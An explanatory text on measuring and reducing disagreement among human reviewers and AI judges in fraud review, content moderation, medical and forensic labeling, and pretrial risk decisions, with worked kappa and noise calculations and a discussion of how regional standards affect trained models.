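Suppose reviewers A and B estimate the chance of fraud for two payments, and the bank slips the same payments into their queues again a month later:

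| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 71%, 67% | 41%, 45% | 56% |
| Reviewer B | 53%, 49% | 35%, 39% | 44% |

The overall average is 50%, and each reviewer's average is 6 points away from it, so level noise is 6. A is 9 points above the average for payment 1 (69 against 60) and 3 points above it for payment 2 (43 against 40). Each gap differs by 3 points from A's average gap of 6, and B's gaps below the average are the same size, so stable pattern noise is 3. Each reviewer's two estimates for a payment lie 2 points either side of their average, so occasion noise is 2. System noise is the square root of the sum of the three squares (36 + 9 + 4 = 49), which is 7 points.

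Because the squares add up, it pays to tackle the largest part first. Removing the difference in level would cut system noise from 7 points to about 3.6, while removing occasion noise would cut it only to about 6.7. (A real calculation would need many more reviewers and payments, because averages of so few judgments are unreliable.)

Slips mostly appear as occasion noise, and differences in severity mostly appear as level noise. Unclear rules tend to produce stable pattern noise because each reviewer settles on their own reading. Conflicts of values can appear as level or pattern noise, and the formula includes them in unwanted variation even if both positions are defensible. Like kappa, the formula does not measure error that reviewers share. If A and B both overestimated fraud by 20 points, system noise would still be 7.

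### Agreement in security, medicine and fraud

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, had three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company judge the same 2,000 security alerts. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, asked ten emergency doctors whether each of 36 ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity, showed a blocked coronary artery. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two of the researchers marked the manipulation tactics described in 228 fraud reports. The kappas varied widely:

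| Task | Who judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | Three analysts | −0.02 |
| ECGs | Five residents (doctors in training) | 0.09 |
| ECGs | Five specialists | 0.40 |
| ECGs | All ten doctors | 0.12 |
| Tactics in fraud reports | Two researchers | 0.68 |

Low agreement is not unusual in medicine. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) found a kappa of 0.19 among five clinicians reading intensive care notes.

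The three security analysts escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of the alerts, but most of their disagreement must have been about which alerts mattered, rather than how strict to be. If they had ranked the alerts identically and differed only in where they drew the line, the other two would also have escalated every alert that the most reluctant analyst did. At these rates, the average kappa would then have been about 0.45, but the actual kappa was −0.02. According to the company's records, half of the 2,000 alerts were threats, but only 14% of those that the most reluctant analyst escalated were. That analyst may have understood the task differently.

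The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which left less than a second and a half per alert. The analysts probably sorted similar alerts in bulk, so they could have repeated one early misjudgment hundreds of times. The result therefore reflects hurried sorting more than careful investigation. Kappa was 0.59 and 0.42 on two queues that the researchers' models had selected, which Ghifiardi and Rachman take as a sign that ranking alerts helps analysts agree. But different pairs of analysts judged those queues, which may account for some of the difference in kappa.

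The ECG study had an independent answer for every case, because all 36 patients had undergone angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The specialists agreed with one another much more than the residents did, yet their majority verdict still missed 8 of the 24 blockages. The task was harder because the doctors did not know the patients' symptoms or ages. They were also asked whether a blockage was causing a STEMI, a kind of heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern, but the answer key included blockages without that pattern, so some of the misses may have been reasonable answers to the question they were asked.

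The fraud figure measures agreement between researchers with forensic training on the tactics fraudsters used. It does not show how often bank investigators would agree that a payment was fraudulent. Kappa fell to 0.48 for "liking", where the fraudster wins the victim's affection, and 0.49 for "reciprocity", where the victim feels obliged to return a favour. Fewer than 30 reports contained either tactic, and kappa is unstable when one answer is that rare.

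Rarity can also make kappa low when raw agreement is high. In *AStockArena* (2026), an evaluation of AI trading agents, two annotators gave 1,221 of 1,293 items the same rating, or 94.4%. Nearly all the items were "coherent", though, so chance alone would have produced 89.1% agreement:

kappa = (0.944 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 0.49

One annotator chose "partially coherent" 15 times and the other chose it 77 times, so most of the disagreement comes from how strictly each applied a single boundary. A bank that compares kappas between queues with different fraud rates should also report raw agreement and each reviewer's confirmation rate.

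### Reviewers who contradict themselves

Neither the security analysts nor the doctors judged the same case twice, so these studies cannot separate occasion noise from stable differences between people. Akar and colleagues asked each of two AI models about every ECG in five separate sessions. The kappa for agreement between a model's own answers was 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing several reviewers with one language model would therefore not be enough to make the labels consistent.

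Researchers have tested forensic examiners in the same way. For *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparisons by firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) sent examiners bullets and cartridge cases they had already compared, without telling them the items were repeats. When the items came from the same gun, examiners repeated their earlier conclusion 78% of the time, and two different examiners agreed 67% of the time. Examiners therefore differed from a colleague in 33% of these comparisons and from their own earlier conclusion in 22%, so much of the apparent disagreement between examiners was inconsistency within each one. When the items came from different guns, examiners repeated their earlier conclusion 65% of the time, and two different examiners agreed 37% of the time. Many of the changes were between a definite answer and "inconclusive".

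*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which examines the same experiment, warns that a kappa above zero means little by itself. In a simplified model where examiners either see the answer clearly or make an informed guess, kappa is the share of answers they see clearly. Under that model, the ECG specialists' kappa of 0.40 would mean they guessed 60% of the time, though real judgments rarely fit neatly into those two categories.

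### Disputed decisions on Reddit

Researchers can find disagreements in ordinary work records, without running a special test. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, containing 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments. They counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and 46% of those actions were in cases where a bot was one of the moderators.

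In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last. Of these, 93% were removals that a person immediately reversed. Many of the bots used lists of banned words. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on its list for a banned topic. A person who restores such a comment is correcting a crude rule, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that two people disagreed.

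It is less clear how often people disputed one another's decisions. Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of disputed actions came from cases with only human moderators, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%. A dispute involves at least two actions, so both figures can be right only if the human-only disputes averaged more than 27 actions each. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

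The reasons moderators recorded fit the distinction between clear and unclear rules. Trolling, which depends on what the writer intended, accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting violations made up almost 11% of undisputed cases. However, only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason, and the communities were mostly political ones that had chosen to publish their logs.

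### Whether the last action is correct

Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as the correct answer because it stood. The last action accurately describes the outcome, but it is weak evidence that the decision was correct.

Some reversals are unrelated to a comment's merits. Bulk actions, such as removing a whole discussion and later reinstating it, make up about 40% of the log. Undisputed decisions may also be wrong, since many stood only because nobody else reviewed them.

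The final decision may also go to the person with the most authority. Among 11,587 pairs of opposing human decisions, the moderator who reversed the other had on average 51 days more seniority (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. But newcomers may choose not to challenge senior colleagues they think are wrong, which would produce the same gap. The gap is also small given that the moderators' joining dates span more than a decade, and the researchers could find those dates for only 60% of the human moderators.

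They also asked language models to predict the last action from the comment and the community's rules. The best open model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot and 0.51 on disputes between people. Approvals and removals were equally common in the test, so random guessing would have scored about 0.5. Disputes between people may be hard to judge without the surrounding conversation, or the last action may be partly arbitrary. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The model also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases with a bot, possibly because these included many crude removals that nobody checked.

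A team that trains a model on such logs could ask a new panel to judge a sample of cases, including undisputed ones, without telling the panel the earlier outcomes.

### Choosing a remedy

Each cause of disagreement leaves a different trace, which suggests where to start:

| Cause | Sign | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The reviewer changes the verdict on a second look | Automatic checks and blind double review |
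| Missing information | Reviewers agree once they have the same file | A standard set of evidence, and escalation when it is incomplete |
| Unclear rule | Disputes gather around one phrase or category | A sharper rule with borderline examples |
| Differing severity | One reviewer confirms more cases of every kind | Calibration meetings and gold sets |
| Conflict of values | Reviewers agree on the facts and the rule's meaning but still disagree | A decision by whoever is responsible for the policy |

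A sharper rule gives reviewers something they can check instead of relying on an impression. The bank could define spending abroad as "out of character" if the cardholder has not used the card outside the country for a year, unless the purchase is at the destination of a recently booked flight. Details like these usually come from real disagreements. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two engineers used a draft rulebook to sort about a fifth of 156 technical failures by cause. They settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules before five engineers labeled the full set. A later check of 31 cases gave a kappa of 0.89, but the study reports no kappa for the draft, so we can't tell how much the rewriting helped.

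In a calibration meeting, reviewers judge the same cases separately and then compare their answers. Practice without this comparison may do little to reduce disagreement. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, five analysts labeled the same 20 emails in each of eight rounds, without feedback or discussion. Their agreement started low and tended to fall, although eight of the ten analysts in the wider study thought they had improved. The researchers recommend training sessions to build a shared standard but did not test any.

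Gold sets can check reviewers before they start and while they work. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that draw on stored documents, required its 32 annotators to score at least 95% on 100 test items before they began. Two annotators then read each paper, and a third settled any disagreement. The median kappa was 0.87 across the 14 fields with fixed categories. However, the researchers filled in identical answers for both annotators wherever the log contained no disagreement, so any unlogged disagreement would count as agreement in that figure.

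A gold set can also be too easy. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed at once on 65% of the questions, and adjudication settled another 29%. The researchers excluded the remaining 6%, mostly because both experts had declined to answer. That is sensible in a test with right and wrong answers, but a bank that built its gold set this way would test reviewers on clearer cases than those in their daily queue. It could keep a separate set of unresolved cases to check whether reviewers recognise when the evidence is insufficient.

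In blind double review, a second person judges the case without seeing the first verdict. This catches most slips. If two reviewers each make independent slips on 5% of yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them will be wrong on 9.5%, and their disagreement will reveal those cases. Both will be wrong, and therefore agree, on only 0.25%. Double review doesn't catch errors that occur because both reviewers misread the rules in the same way.

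The cost is high. At the disagreement rate in the earlier kappa example, giving all 2,000 monthly flags a second review would require 2,000 extra reviews and about 400 adjudications. Double-reviewing a random tenth would need 200 extra reviews and 40 adjudications, an increase of 12% in the workload. That would be enough to find unclear rules and unusually strict reviewers, but it would leave most individual slips uncorrected. (Statistical methods can also combine several verdicts without a meeting.)

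### Meta's system for judging business agents

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta combines several of these remedies. The company's business agents are chatbots that answer customers on behalf of merchants. A language model called a judge assesses whether a conversation succeeded and, if it failed, whether the chatbot made a mistake or the merchant had never supplied the necessary information. The review works as follows:

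1. The judge and a human reviewer label the conversation separately. The reviewer does not see the judge's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, a reviewer chosen for the quality of past work sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
3. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.
4. Staff trace each settled disagreement to a cause. They correct the reviewer, rewrite the guideline or improve the judge.

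The settled cases are also used to refresh a gold set, and some cases from that set are placed unannounced in reviewers' ordinary queues. Meta reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on tests held every two weeks. New versions of the judge are tested on a separate set that stays fixed, so that changes in the gold set aren't mistaken for changes in the judge.

Step 4 matters most for training data. If the bank treated every overturned verdict as a reviewer's mistake, it would keep retraining people who were following a badly written rule.

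Luo and Gao measure quality against the audited labels with the net detection rate:

net detection rate = share of real problems detected − share of problem-free cases wrongly marked

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one whose answers are uninformative scores 0. This score is preferred to agreement, which can fall while the labels improve if some reviewers start noticing faults that all of them used to miss. The judge had been in use for more than a year by the first audit, but it scored −0.02 at detecting the chatbot's own failures. At the last reported audit it scored 0.55, and human reviewers working with it scored 0.61.

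The combined process was also more accurate than the reviewers or the judge alone at deciding whether the chatbot had completed its task. For one chatbot, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the reviewers and 76% for the judge. For another, the figures were 82%, 75% and 75%. The results are encouraging, but Luo and Gao give no margins of error. Meta also changed the guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training over the same period, so it is impossible to tell which change helped.

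The design has two weak points. If the judge and the reviewer make the same mistake, it passes step 2 and only an audit can catch it. The person who settles a disagreement also reads the judge's reasoning before deciding, which could bias them toward the judge's view.

### RE-AD: checking labels as people write them

Uber's data-labeling business tries to catch mistakes before labelers submit their work. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits written guidelines into single rules and checks each piece of work against them in about two seconds. Ordinary code checks formatting, such as word count. A small language model checks simple rules, such as a ban on profanity, and a larger one checks subjective rules, such as keeping a professional tone.

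During a month of live use, labelers accepted and fixed 82% of the errors the tool flagged and dismissed the other 18% as false alarms. The study had no comparison group, and Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that interface changes and the labelers' growing experience may have contributed.

The 82% also doesn't measure how many flags were correct. In a test on artificial conversations with planted errors, only 62% to 67% of the tool's flags were correct, depending on the labeler's simulated skill. For subjective rules, 40% were correct. The live work may have involved easier rules, or labelers may have accepted some wrong flags because changing a sentence was quicker than disputing the flag. Comparing a sample of the "fixed" work with the original would help distinguish these explanations.

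The tool is well suited to catching careless mistakes and violations of precise rules. It could do harm when rules are subjective, because it pushes every labeler towards the same interpretation of a word like "professional", which the client may not share. Uber therefore presents the tool's flags as suggestions that labelers can ignore.

### What discussion can settle

Discussion works best when one reviewer has evidence the other missed. For example, a reviewer who didn't see a note about the cardholder's holiday will probably change the verdict when a colleague points it out. Discussion helps less when reviewers disagree about how much inconvenience to impose on customers, because neither has evidence like this to show the other.

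Experiments with paid online workers broadly support this. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues had workers discuss texts they had classified differently, using one objective task and one subjective task. Whether the workers reached agreement depended on how divided they were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case. Discussion also improved accuracy. *Cicero* (2019) tested a system in which workers with opposing answers argued in real time. On a task of identifying relationships stated in sentences, the system raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed them general justifications.

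Those gains came from tasks whose answers the researchers could check. The main objection to adjudication is that people may adopt the view of the most senior or confident person even when it is wrong. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate factual quantities several times. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve. The students saw only numbers. People in a review meeting usually share their reasons as well as their judgments, so the meeting can spread both good evidence and conformity.

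A single reviewer's labels can also drift towards a group's. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a gold set of 1,200 AI security incidents labeled by one reviewer. The reviewer's blind labels differed from the consensus of several AI models 75% of the time, but the final labels differed in only 553 cases, or 46%. If the 75% covers the whole set, the reviewer must have changed at least 347 labels to match the consensus. The reviewer may have corrected real mistakes or may have just deferred to the models. We can't tell which without a second person's independent labels.

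Something similar may have happened at Meta. Some months after the improvements that Luo and Gao report, the human reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audited labels on any measure. Luo and Gao conclude that the reviewers' accuracy could no longer be measured, and they warn against taking the result to mean that the reviewers were perfect.

An organisation can make conformity less likely by having everyone record a verdict before the meeting, keeping those verdicts afterwards and letting the most junior person speak first. The adjudicator can receive the evidence and arguments without names or ranks, and should be free to leave a case unresolved. Where the true answer later becomes known, the organisation can also check whether adjudication helps. The bank could take the payments its reviewers disagreed about, wait for cardholders' complaints, and compare how often the original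 and adjudicated verdicts were right. If the adjudicated verdicts were right no more often, the meetings would be producing agreement without improving the labels.

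## When regions and offices apply different standards

Calibration meetings help reviewers in the same office label cases more consistently, but they don't resolve differences between offices that hold separate meetings and settle on different standards.

Suppose the bank stops using one queue for its North and South offices and sends each office the flagged payments from its own region. A few months later, North's reviewers confirm 30% of their flags as fraud and South's confirm 15%. The bank's response should depend on the cause.

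### Four explanations for the same gap

- Case mix. The North might have more tourists and more stolen cards, so that more of its flags are correct.
- Law or policy. South might have to get a signed denial from the cardholder before it records a fraud, while North does not.
- Cultural reading. Three large purchases of gold in a week may look like theft to one reviewer and like a wedding to another.
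- Local habit. South's first manager may have disliked confirming anything without a phone call, and everyone hired since has picked this up.

If two offices label differently because they see different kinds of cases, the labels are right and the bank should not change them. If the offices follow different policies, the bank should record which policy applied to each label. If they interpret behavior differently because of culture, one office's reading may reflect knowledge that the other lacks, or a stereotype. Habit is a poor reason for a difference, but it is not obvious which office has the bad habit.

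Raw override rates can't separate these explanations, because a rate depends on both the cases and the people judging them. If 30% of North's flags and 15% of South's are fraud, reviewers who share one standard and make no mistakes would produce these figures. Equal rates can also mislead. If South had more fraud but a stricter standard for confirming it, both offices might confirm 20% of flags, and the matching rates would hide the difference in standards.

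### Swapping cases between offices

The bank can learn more by having the offices judge each other's payments. Say it copies a random 200 flags from each office into the other's queue, without the original verdicts, and gets these confirmation rates:

| | North's payments | South's payments |
|---|---|---|
| North's reviewers | 30% | 24% |
| South's reviewers | 21% | 15% |

On the same payments, the confirmation rate of South's reviewers is 9 percentage points lower than that of North's. Reviewers in both offices also confirm South's payments at a rate 6 points lower than North's payments. So 6 points of the 15-point gap between the offices come from the cases, and the other 9 come from the reviewers or their rules. With 400 payments judged twice, the margin of error on the 9 points is about 3 points either way, provided nearly all the disagreements are in the same direction.

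To split the 9 points further, the bank could repeat the exchange with one set of written rules for everybody. If the gap shrinks to 4 points, the other 5 came from differences in policy. Separating cultural reading from habit is harder. The bank could compare several offices within one region, since offices with the same law, language and customers have little reason to differ except habit. It could also ask reviewers to explain their decisions and then check the explanations, for example by testing whether gold purchases do rise in the wedding season.

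Random assignment takes less work than an exchange because nobody has to judge a payment twice. The bank sends each new payment to one of the two offices at random, so both receive the same mix on average, and any large gap in their confirmation rates must come from the reviewers or the rules. The study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang relied on near-random assignment. But this method compares only averages. If North and South each confirm 20% of payments but choose different ones, their rates will match, and only an exchange will reveal the disagreement.

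Both methods can go wrong when a case requires local knowledge. A northern reviewer who can't read a southern customer's message will make mistakes that look like the result of a different standard. The fairest test uses cases that both offices can investigate fully, though the offices may differ more on other cases.

### What a model learns from two standards

Different standards matter most for uncertain cases. Take payments with a 50% chance of fraud. North confirms anything above 30%, so it labels all of them as fraud. South confirms only above 70%, so it labels all of them as genuine. A model that sees the labels but not the offices learns the share marked as fraud, which here is simply North's share of the cases. If the offices supply equal numbers of these payments, the model learns 50%. If North supplies three quarters, it learns 75%. The same calculation applies to every payment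 between the two thresholds:

| True chance of fraud | North's label | South's label | Score with equal shares | Score with three quarters from North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Genuine | Genuine | 0% | 0% |
| 30% to 70% | Fraud | Genuine | 50% | 75% |
| Above 70% | Fraud | Fraud | 100% | 100% |

A score of 50% matches neither office's judgment, since North would treat these payments as fraud and South as genuine. It equals the true chance of fraud for the payments in the example only by coincidence. The model gives the same 50% to payments whose true chance is 35% or 65%, because their labels look identical.

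The move from 50% to 75% is more worrying because North can cause it just by hiring more reviewers, with no change in fraud. If the bank blocks payments that score above 60%, it will then start blocking every payment in the middle group, in both regions.

Leaving the region out of the model's inputs doesn't prevent this, because other inputs can reveal the region. Suppose northern customers make 90% of the middle-group payments at one supermarket chain. North's reviewers will have labeled that 90% as fraud, so the model will learn to score the chain's middle-group payments at 90%. At a chain where northern customers make only 10% of these payments, it will learn to score them at 10%. A southern customer who shops at the first chain while travelling then gets something close to North's standard. The language of a message or the customer's phone network could also reveal the region.

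Engineers can check for such proxies by training a second model to predict the reviewing office from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are accurate, deleting the region field has achieved little. Deleting the proxies too could remove useful information, since a merchant that helps identify the office may also have an unusual amount of real fraud.

### Kentucky judges and the same risk scores

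Judges in the same state can apply the same law and use the same risk tool and still decide very differently. In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, The Intercept (2020) reported. The default for defendants at low or moderate risk was release without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overruled that default about two-thirds of the time, with wide variation between judges. The release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, when it would have risen by 37 points if every judge had followed the default.

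The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* also describes wide differences between counties. County figures have the same weakness as the bank's raw override rates, because county courts hear different mixes of crimes. Comparing defendants with the same risk score removes part of that difference, but judges also see details that the score leaves out.

Some of the variation is probably personal. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed a tool's release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history and the grade of the charge. The area a judge represented helped predict how often they followed the tool, but so did their age and previous occupation,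 which have no obvious connection with the law or the caseload.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a risk score from the effect of a recommendation based on it. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see each defendant's predicted risk but received no advice on what to do about it. After that date, a low or moderate score came with a recommendation against money bail, while a high score did not. Albright compared how decisions changed in the two groups and found that bail decisions without money rose by 50% in the low and moderate group. (Actual releases rose by much less, perhaps partly because some defendants had always got out by paying.)

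Part of the 50% rise came from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. The recommendation also had an effect when judges learned nothing new from the score. Decisions without money bail increased by about 15 percentage points among defendants with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant is later rearrested.

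The same thing could lead the bank's offices to adopt different standards without intending to, for example if North's software displayed "recommend: confirm" above 30% and South's displayed it above 70%. An organisation that compares offices should therefore first check that their reviewers see the same screen.

### Arabic posts that Facebook removed

Whether a post breaks a rule depends much more on how people read it than whether a payment is fraudulent, which is a matter of fact. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. They recruited 106 annotators from Arab countries, ten for each post, without telling them where the posts came from or that Facebook had removed them. The annotators judged each post against a translation of Facebook's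 rules and then said whether they personally thought it should be removed.

Annotators applying the rules found no violation in 59% of judgments. When they gave their own opinion, they favoured keeping the post in 71%. In at least 12% of judgments, then, an annotator found a violation in a post they would personally have left up. This suggests that people can apply a rule they disagree with, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a central standard.

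Annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 when they applied the written rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinion. The rules appear to have helped, but probably less than these figures suggest, because the opinions leaned more heavily towards keeping posts, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. The kappas correspond to two annotators giving the same answer about 77% of the time under the rules and 74% on personal opinion.

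The annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hate speech against Jews, but mostly disagreed about support for Palestinians and for Palestinian armed groups and their leaders. For instance, none of the ten thought Facebook should remove a post asking God's mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook's rules forbid praise for people engaged in terrorist activity, but the definition given to the annotators did not name any groups. The study cannot show whether the annotators read "terrorist" differently from the company for cultural reasons or lacked a list of groups that the company's own reviewers had.

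The data also can't show how Arab annotators differ from others, because nobody from outside the region judged the same posts. Some AI safety datasets allow that comparison because people in several countries rated the same chatbot answers. Any gap between countries in those datasets can't be due to raters seeing different material, but it could still come from differences in translation or in how each country's raters were recruited.

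The 59% is not an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation either, because Magdy and colleagues gathered the posts through one researcher's Facebook followers and their contacts, and 93% of the people who submitted posts considered Facebook highly biased. These users had appealed two-thirds of the removals and won in only 16 cases, so if many of the removals were wrong, appeals had done little to correct the labels.

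Moderation professionals share some of the annotators' doubts. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. Blackwell concludes that the search for universal rules produces vague policies with a Western outlook, and that automated enforcement makes this worse. The participants agreed that good moderation is both consistent and contextual, but those aims conflict when the same words mean different things in different places. Facebook's treatment of the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", was consistent in a narrow sense. The company removed posts containing the word until 2024, when it announced that it would remove them only if they broke another rule.

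### Five ways to handle the difference

An organisation that finds two standards in its labels can impose one, or it can build the difference into the system:

| Response | Result for a payment with a 50% chance of fraud | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One central standard | The same verdict in both offices | Choosing the standard, training reviewers and relabeling old cases |
| Office as a model input | 100% for North, 0% for South | The model copies bad habits as well as good reasons |
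| Separate thresholds | One score, two decisions | Someone must reset the thresholds when the mix of labels changes |
| Separate models | 100% for North, 0% for South | Less data for each model and twice the testing |
| Policy text or past cases supplied with each decision | Whatever the local text or cases imply | Clear rules or well-labeled cases for every region |

A small, closely supervised team can apply a central standard consistently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently applied the rules of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts and reached a kappa of 0.81. In *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu in five rounds. In each round, reviewers rechecked a random 10% without seeing the first label, and the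 moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. Few organisations supervise several distant offices this closely. Kentucky's experience suggests that a central recommendation can change local decisions substantially without making them uniform.

Adding the reviewing office as an input takes much less work than relabeling, because the old labels become consistent once the model accounts for which office supplied them. Engineers can then apply North's standard everywhere by setting the office to "North" whenever the model scores a new payment. This works only if North has judged enough payments of the kinds that southern customers make.

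Separate thresholds can work even with pooled labels. When North and South supply equal shares of the labels, payments in the middle group score 50%, so thresholds of 40% in North and 60% in South reproduce each office's standard. But once North supplies three quarters of the labels, the middle group scores 75%, which is above South's threshold, so the system flags all of those payments in South as well.

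Separate models avoid that problem, and *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites work reporting that platforms often train one for each policy. The paper also cites evidence that equally accurate moderation models can label the same post differently because of minor choices in training. Two regional models would therefore disagree on some cases for reasons unrelated to either region's standard.

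### Supplying the policy text

CoPE is a small language model that takes a written policy and a post and predicts whether the post breaks the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted it to follow the policy's text instead of a general idea of what is offensive, so they trained it on policies that contradict one another. For each topic, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions, and for some topics they also made small changes to the definitions. The same post appeared in the training data with opposite labels under different policies, so the model could get both right only by using the policy text.

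If North labels a payment "fraud" and South labels the same payment "genuine", the labels contradict each other, but the bank can use both as correct training examples if it includes each office's written rule with its label.

On hate speech, CoPE had an F1 of 91%, and GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, had 87%. Both scored 84% on an outside set of hate speech. CoPE did worse on harassment, at 73%, but GPT-4o scored only 30%. An AI tool produced most of the labels for CoPE's own tests, and people mainly checked the cases where two wordings of a policy gave different answers. The scores on those tests therefore partly measure how well CoPE matches that tool.

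The method needs policies clear enough for two people applying them separately to reach an F1 of at least 0.9 against each other. The Arabic study's figures imply that two of its annotators would have reached only about 0.72. A region would have to write much more precise rules before CoPE could follow them reliably, and some of its standards might be impossible to state that precisely. Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out rules that depend on a writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and they tested only US English.

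### Supplying past cases

Lu and colleagues use earlier decisions instead of a written policy:

1. A model condenses each post into a fixed format, with its main claim, its topic and the phrases that might break a rule.
2. Software finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labeled cases.
3. Each of these cases counts as one vote for its own label, provided it is similar enough to the new post.
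4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

To change the policy, staff relabel the affected cases and leave the models alone. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, using a policy revision that changed the labels of 20% of the posts. The table gives precision and recall averaged over four levels of risk:

| Method | Before the revision | After the revision |
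|---|---|---|
| Voting by past cases | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% and 76.6% | 65.1% and 65.6% |

The second column probably overstates the case library's advantage. A model still applying the old policy would be right on about 77% of the posts whose labels had not changed, or 62% of all posts. With a few lucky matches among the rest, its accuracy would be close to the fine-tuned model's. The test may therefore mostly compare updated labels with outdated ones, and retraining might have closed much of the gap. The library's lead of about 7 points before the revision is better evidence for the method.

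The test concerned a change over time, but the design could also work for two regions if each case in the library had a northern and a southern label. Most of the work is relabeling. If the revision affected the same share of the library as of the other posts, staff had to relabel about 8,000 cases.

Mixing both offices' verdicts in one library would be a mistake, because the vote would apply the larger office's standard to nearly every borderline payment. If three quarters of the cases came from North, at least 9 of the 16 payments most similar to a borderline one would have North's label about 97% of the time.

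Majumdar and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance by giving general-purpose AI models either Bluesky's policy or examples of its past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, too few for that difference to be meaningful. However, examples cost 2.7 times as much as the policy text with one commercial model and 32 times as much with another, and they made an open model run about 6.5 times slower. Much of the extra cost and time came from including whole posts with their images in every request, which Lu and colleagues' voting system does not do.

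Even a full written policy leaves room for interpretation. When two models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different parts of Bluesky's rules. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard is equal treatment. Two customers who make the same payment, or two defendants with the same record, should not get different results because of where they live. Local discretion can also hide discrimination. The Intercept reported on 2019 research in which Kentucky judges overrode moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. In a 2024 draft, Albright found that differences in how closely judges followed recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The abstract of the 2025 version does not include this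 finding.

Release rates for Black and white defendants can differ even if no judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose a lenient judge releases 70% of defendants with a certain score and a strict judge releases 40%. If 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants with that score come before the strict judge, and the rest come before the lenient one, 52% of the Black defendants and 61% of the white defendants will be released.

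Different local standards can be justified because the same decision can have different consequences in each region. By the earlier cost formula for acting without a further review, North's 30% threshold is right if missing a fraud costs about 2.3 times as much as blocking a genuine payment. South's 70% threshold is right if blocking a genuine payment costs about 2.3 times as much as missing a fraud, perhaps because many southern customers have no other way to pay. If both conditions hold, a shared 50% threshold would make both regions worse off. Chen and colleagues take a similar view in REFINE, treating inconsistent verdicts as differing operational standards.

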